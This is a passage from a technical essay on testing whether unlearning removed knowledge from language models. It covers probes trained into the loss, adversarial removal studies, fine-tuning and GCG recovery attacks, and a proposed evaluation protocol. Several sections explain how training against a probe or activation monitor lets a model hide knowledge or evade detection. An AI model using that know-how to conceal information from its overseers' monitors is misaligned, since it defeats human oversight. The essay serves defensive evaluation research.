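| LUNAR | Hidden states behind refusals | Rounding the weights to 4 bits | Developers only | Word overlap of at most 0.17 |

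The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the models, facts and attacks differ. The LUNAR paper does not include fine-tuning attacks, which defeated most of the other methods, and the PARS paper does not include tests on pretrained knowledge. On pretrained knowledge, the methods that filter their updates resisted fine-tuning best, and CIR is the only one of these with an independent result here.

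### A model that never learned the material

Most of these tests lack a control that probes also need, a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger had one for the invented birthdays. For hazardous biology, the control would require pretraining on filtered data, which they dismissed in 2024 as impractical because the data sets are so large. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does filter the pretraining data, and presents this as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

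Filtering meets Deeb and Roger's definition for any fact that appears only in the removed text. It doesn't meet the definition if the filter missed some passages or if the model can work out the fact from the remaining text. A filtered model can therefore serve as a reference for a model that lacks the knowledge only to the extent that the filter was thorough.

The tester could run the same attack on such a model and on the RMU model. Suppose Che's fine-tuning raised a filtered model from 27% to 35% on the biology questions. Those 8 points would be new learning from the biology papers in the fine-tuning data, and only the part of RMU's score above 35% would count as leftover knowledge. The original model's rise from 70% to 71% under tampering can't replace this comparison, because that model already had the knowledge and tampering could add little.

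A determined attacker can also teach a filtered model the missing knowledge, but has to supply that knowledge and pay for the training, whereas a single training step on 64 examples restored much of the knowledge in most of Che's unlearned models. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot help a developer who receives a deletion request for an existing model.

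## What a probe still proves after training has optimized against it

A developer who receives a deletion request for an existing model has to train the knowledge away and then show that it is gone. The developer can put a probe's score into the training loss, as PARS does, and can report the score afterwards as evidence that the knowledge has left the hidden states. However, the score is weaker evidence once training has optimized against the probe.

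### Two ways to get a low score

Suppose a probe can't detect Carmen Montenegro's genre in an unlearned model's hidden states. If the probe played no part in training, the hidden states most likely no longer encode the genre, because a model that still encoded it would usually do so in a form the probe could read. If the developer trained the model to lower the probe's score, training may instead have moved the genre into a form the probe misses, such as a difference in spread between classes whose averages are equal. That would lower the loss by the same amount as removing the genre.

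Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{gone} \mid \text{low score})}{P(\text{present} \mid \text{low score})} = \frac{P(\text{gone})}{P(\text{present})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{gone})}{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{present})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a low score supports forgetting. Training against the probe raises the ratio's denominator, which is the chance of a low score from a model that still has the knowledge. In an invented example, a model that has lost the knowledge after unlearning gets a low score 95% of the time. A model that still has it gets a low score 5% of the time if the probe was not in the loss, and 80% of the time if it was.

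| | Models without the knowledge | Models with it | Low scores, without | Low scores, with | Low scorers that really lack the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe not in the loss | 40 | 60 | 38 | 3 | 93% |
| Probe in the loss, no extra erasure | 40 | 60 | 38 | 48 | 44% |
| Probe in the loss, 20 more models erased | 60 | 40 | 57 | 32 | 64% |

In the last row, the training worked as its advocates hope, and 60 models lost the knowledge instead of 40. But a low score is now weaker evidence that any given model has lost it. Whether to train against a probe is therefore a separate question from whether to trust its score afterwards.

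After training against a probe, a high score keeps more of its value as evidence than a low score does. Training can hide a fact from the probe, but if the probe writes out a fact, the model still contains it, provided the tester has ruled out lucky guesses and patterns in the data.

Linear erasure is the extreme case. After LEACE, a fully trained linear probe scores exactly at chance on the data used to fit the eraser, whatever else the hidden states contain. Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are therefore 1, so the score doesn't change the odds. He et al. call this kind of check a probe-to-chance audit and conclude that it provides no evidence about leakage on new data.

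### A new classifier finds what the adversary missed

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) measured how misleading a classifier can be after a model has been trained against it. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, encoded each tweet as a vector. One classifier used the vector for the main task, predicting either the tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector, and a gradient reversal layer trained the LSTM to make it fail. The race labels came from an automatic method based on location and wording, so they largely track dialect.

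After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the LSTM and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets. Each attribute had two equally common values, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Main task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training, % | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training, % |
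|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's accuracy stayed close to 50% in all four settings. In the first, it was 49.0% after 50 passes over the data, while the attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that neither the model nor the adversary had seen, the attacker reached 59.7%. For gender, the attacker kept 84% of its original advantage over guessing, although training would have looked completely successful judging by the adversary's score alone.

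Elazar and Goldberg found that the information survived even in the tweets that the adversary had trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%. So the leak was not limited to tweets that the LSTM and the adversary hadn't seen. Tweets that nearly all attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suspect that rare words appear too seldom in training for the adversary's gradient to remove the information they carry. If so, facts about obscure people may be hard to remove from a language model for the same reason.

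*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, found that these results mostly did not carry over to other data. It tested the gender and age attackers on tweets, blogs and reviews from other sources. After adversarial training, the gender attacker was right 53.7% of the time on held-out tweets from the original collection, but 48.3% to 52.6% of the time on other sources. The age attacker fell from 53.5% to about 50% on hotel reviews and social media posts, though it reached 55.1% on blogs. Attackers trained on a model without adversarial training did no better on new sources, and their accuracy for age dropped from 67.9% to about 51% or less.

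The gender and age attackers had therefore mostly learned quirks of one sample. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the attacker had done better on new tweets than on old ones, and they call their results orthogonal to the main claim of the 2018 paper. Their study is a reason to test unlearning with a new probe on new data, since the tester may otherwise mistake patterns in the sample for leftover knowledge.

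### Probes that pick up the wrong features

Elazar and Goldberg's results leave open whether a better adversary would have worked. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that the problem is more fundamental, because a probe for a concept tends to use features that represent something else.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the first encoding a concept to remove and the second encoding something to keep. The states $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ have the concept, and $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$ lack it. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate sorts all four correctly, and the nearest states are 1 away from its boundary. A classifier that weights both coordinates equally also sorts them correctly, but its nearest states are 1.41 away. Training that maximizes this distance therefore picks the second classifier, and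 logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on linearly separable data. Kumar and colleagues prove that maximizing the distance produces a classifier that uses the kept feature whenever that feature also separates the states closest to the boundary.

Suppose the developer deletes the direction this classifier uses, as INLP does. The state $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0, 0)$ and loses the feature the developer wanted to keep. The state $(3, -1)$ becomes $(2, -2)$, which still contains the concept, and the feature to keep doubles in magnitude. A probe for dangerous virology could go wrong in the same way by relying on ordinary virology wherever the two occur together.

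Their second theorem concerns adversarial training of a linear layer on top of frozen hidden states. It compares a correct layer, which drops the concept, with an incorrect one that keeps part of it. Under the theorem's assumptions, the probe is equally accurate on both, and the incorrect layer gives a larger margin on the main task. Under further assumptions, the incorrect layer also has the lower combined loss, so training would favor it.

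The proof also shows why 50% probe accuracy can be the wrong target. If the concept and the main task agree in 80% of examples, a probe can still predict the concept 80% of the time from the task features alone, even when the layer has completely dropped the concept. In the experiments on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether one contradicts the other, the probe's accuracy stopped at about this level. But a layer that had kept the concept could have given the same accuracy.

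Kumar and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on classifiers that did not use the concept because they were trained on data where it never varied. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. In a synthetic task, INLP eventually reduced main-task accuracy to chance. When the concept and the task agreed 80% of the time and removal stopped at the first drop in accuracy, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%. Adversarial training made a clean classifier start using the concept after about six rounds.

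To detect this, they compare accuracy on the examples that break the usual pattern, such as contradictions without negation words:

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}^*(S_{\min})}\right|$$

$S_{\min}$ is the set of these examples, $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ is the tested classifier's accuracy on them, and $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is a clean classifier's. If the clean classifier gets 80% of them right and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered this score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and it made no significant difference on two sets of tweets.

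The theorems assume linear classifiers on frozen hidden states, but unlearning changes the layers below the probe. Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that other probe-based methods fail in similar ways. They also object to counting a readable concept as a failure, because the classifier may not use it. That is reasonable for fairness, but it is a problem for unlearning because someone who has a model's weights can use information that the model itself ignores.

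### Better probes in the loss, or different ones outside it

One response to these results is to keep retraining the probe as the model changes, so that its score describes the current model. This improves on the fixed logit lens losses of Patil and colleagues, but Elazar and Goldberg's adversary trained continuously and still missed much of the information it was trained to detect. Resetting its weights every few passes over the data did not help.

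Training against stronger probes has had mixed results. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000. This never reduced the leakage of race in the sentiment task, though the largest adversary cut the gender attacker's advantage over guessing from 8.5 to 5.4 points. Using five adversaries at once lowered the race attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the model could no longer learn the main task. Raising the weight of the adversary's loss fivefold left the sentiment classifier no better than guessing.

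*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chest X-rays in an exploratory experiment with a single training run per setting. Nonlinear probes detected demographic information that linear probes missed. With ordinary training, the score for detecting this information was 0.961, where 0.5 is chance. Training against groups of adversaries lowered it to between 0.521 and 0.771, and the score for the diagnosis fell from 0.840 to between 0.812 and 0.828. Only the strongest of three settings met the target on the test data, and it had missed the target on the development data. A model that gives every patient the same output also met the target, so a low probe score is weak evidence of success unless the developer checks that the model still works.

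An attacker can try a different kind of probe from the one in the loss, however strong that one is. The remaining option is to keep some measurements out of training, which restores the likelihood ratio without requiring a perfect probe. In the last row of the invented example, 57 of the 89 models with low scores lacked the knowledge. Suppose the developer also runs a relearning test that catches 90% of models with leftover knowledge and wrongly flags 5% of models without it. About 54 of the 57 pass, along with 3 of the other 32, so about 94% of the models that pass both tests lack the knowledge. This calculation assumes that the relearning test still catches 90% of the models whose leftover knowledge the probe missed. That is less likely if the developer also used the relearning test to choose the method's settings.

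### PARS, ELM and the lookup layers

PARS uses the same kind of probe in its loss and in its evaluation. Reisizadeh and colleagues define the loss in terms of fully trained probes, but they don't report how many probe updates they made for each model update, so readers can't tell how far the probes lagged behind the model. Testing each probe on held-out questions is also a weaker check than it seems, because the unlearning loss covers the whole forget set, so the model had already trained against probes on the material behind those questions.

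Several of their tests lie outside the loss, and PARS has a smaller lead on most of these than on relearning of news passages. On MUSE News, when an attacker sampled 64 answers per question, the leakage score was 80.6 for PARS, 83.3 for SAM and 96.4 for the original model. They also ran a Greedy Coordinate Gradient search on some forget prompts and appended the resulting string to others:

| Word overlap with the forgotten answer after the search | Original | Best other method | PARS |
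|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.306 | 0.219 (NPO) | 0.198 |
| MUSE News | 0.175 | 0.096 (SAM) | 0.093 |

These results support a modest real effect. They are better evidence for PARS than any probe of the type it trained against.

ELM avoids the problem because its loss acts on the output, and Gandikota and colleagues used linear probes only to evaluate the result. The probes detected some remaining knowledge after unlearning with RepNoise, especially in cybersecurity. They detected little after unlearning with ELM or RMU, but other tests later recovered knowledge from models unlearned with either method. Low scores were therefore common among models that still had the knowledge, even though nobody had trained against the probe. Keeping a probe out of training preserves its likelihood ratio but doesn't make that ratio high. Gandikota and colleagues warn that their method may create "a false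 sense of security", because a model could retain knowledge that their metrics don't detect. They also tested only English.

The probe results on the athletes are not an independent check on the edited models, because Guo and colleagues had already used probes on them to choose the lookup layers. But choosing layers puts much less optimization pressure on the probe results than gradient descent does. The probe only helped to pick one of the 406 possible blocks of adjacent layers in Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers.

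CounterFact is a cleaner comparison because Guo and colleagues chose its layers by path patching, without probes. When the questions were paraphrased or multiple-choice, models edited at the lookup layers still gave the new answer more reliably than the other models did. This supports the choice of layers without the circularity, but it tests only whether the edit carries over to other prompts, not whether the old fact is gone.

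### For and against training on interpretability signals

The argument over probes in the loss is part of a wider disagreement about whether developers should train on interpretability signals. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that they should. If output-level training leaves the knowledge in the hidden states, the developer needs a loss that measures it, and the relearning results on news passages suggest that such a loss can help. Elazar and Goldberg's data also give some support, because adversarial training reduced what a new attacker could recover in every setting they tried. Guo and colleagues suggest that unlearning and editing could also benefit interpretability by serving as a test bed for its methods, which usually lack a known right answer to check against.

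Kumar and colleagues advise caution about removal methods that rely on probes. As alternatives, they point to training on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, or constraining the model's predictions. Neither is easy to apply to unlearning, because the developer wants to remove knowledge from the model and not just from one set of decisions. Elazar and Goldberg accept adversarial training but insist that a developer check the result with a separately trained attacker.

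Reisizadeh and colleagues, who use probes for unlearning themselves, criticize PRISM, a 2025 method that trains a probe to separate harmful from safe hidden states and then pushes harmful states toward the safe side. They argue that PRISM treats the probe as a proxy for knowledge, because moving a state across the probe's boundary need not remove the information in it. Their own method, PARS, sets a stricter test by requiring that its probes fail to write out the text, but it still optimizes a proxy.

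In the BLOCK-EM experiments by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, penalizing the chosen features made harmful answers much rarer, but the behavior came back through other features. The chosen features were useful in training, but checking them alone would have given a false picture of the final model.

Outside unlearning, models trained against activation monitors, which check hidden states for signs of unwanted behavior, have learned to evade some monitors but not others.

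Losing a probe as a measurement matters less when the developer has another way to check the model. In unlearning, the developer can fine-tune the model and see whether the knowledge comes back. A developer who relies on a probe to detect deception may have no comparable test, and training against that probe could leave them with no reliable way to detect it. The case for training on interpretability signals is therefore stronger in unlearning than in many other areas.

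### A protocol for separating training from evaluation

This plan is for a developer who wants to remove 600 independent facts from Llama 2 7B with a PARS-style loss. All the facts go into the forget set. The developer divides the questions about them into three groups of 200: A for choosing settings, B for the tester's own training, and C for final scores.

| | For training and choosing settings | Only for the final evaluation |
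|---|---|---|
| Probe family | Linear generative probes, retrained throughout | New linear probes, and probes with hidden layers of their own |
| Layers | 24, 26, 28 and 30 | All 32, with separate results for the 28 layers outside the loss |
| Data | Forget text and group A | Groups B and C, in new wordings and in a second language |
| Recovery test | Short fine-tuning on related text without the answers | Long fine-tuning on group B, scored on group C, and removal of the unlearning direction |

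1. **Set the pass mark before training.** Run every final test on a model that never learned the facts, and use its scores as the target. If no such model exists, use the scores of probes trained on shuffled answers, and treat a pass as weaker evidence.
2. **Check that the final tests can fail a model.** Build a few models that hide the facts on purpose, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birthdays. The share of these models that pass is a rough estimate of $P(\text{low score} \mid \text{present})$. If most of them pass, the tests need to be stronger.
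3. **Run the method on a model that already lacks the facts.** This adapts the check that Kumar and colleagues propose for clean classifiers. The method should change this model very little. If its hidden states move far, or it starts to avoid the right answers, the method is adding a marker or a habit of avoidance.
4. **Freeze the finished model and train new probes.** Fit several on group B for each layer, from different random starting points, until they stop improving. Pick the layer and probe that recover the most on a reserved part of group B, and then score that probe on group C. This gives the tester the best available probe without letting luck on group C decide which one that is.
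5. **Report the training probes separately.** Their scores show whether the optimization worked. A large gap between them and the new probes of the same family at the same layers means that the model learned to evade the probes in the loss.
6. **Leave one recovery test to someone else.** An outside tester who knows how the unlearning worked should choose it after the developer has frozen the model, so that the developer could not have tuned the method to pass it.
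7. **Use group C once.** If the developer changes the method after seeing these scores, group C has become part of the training process, and the next version needs new facts and at least one new recovery test.
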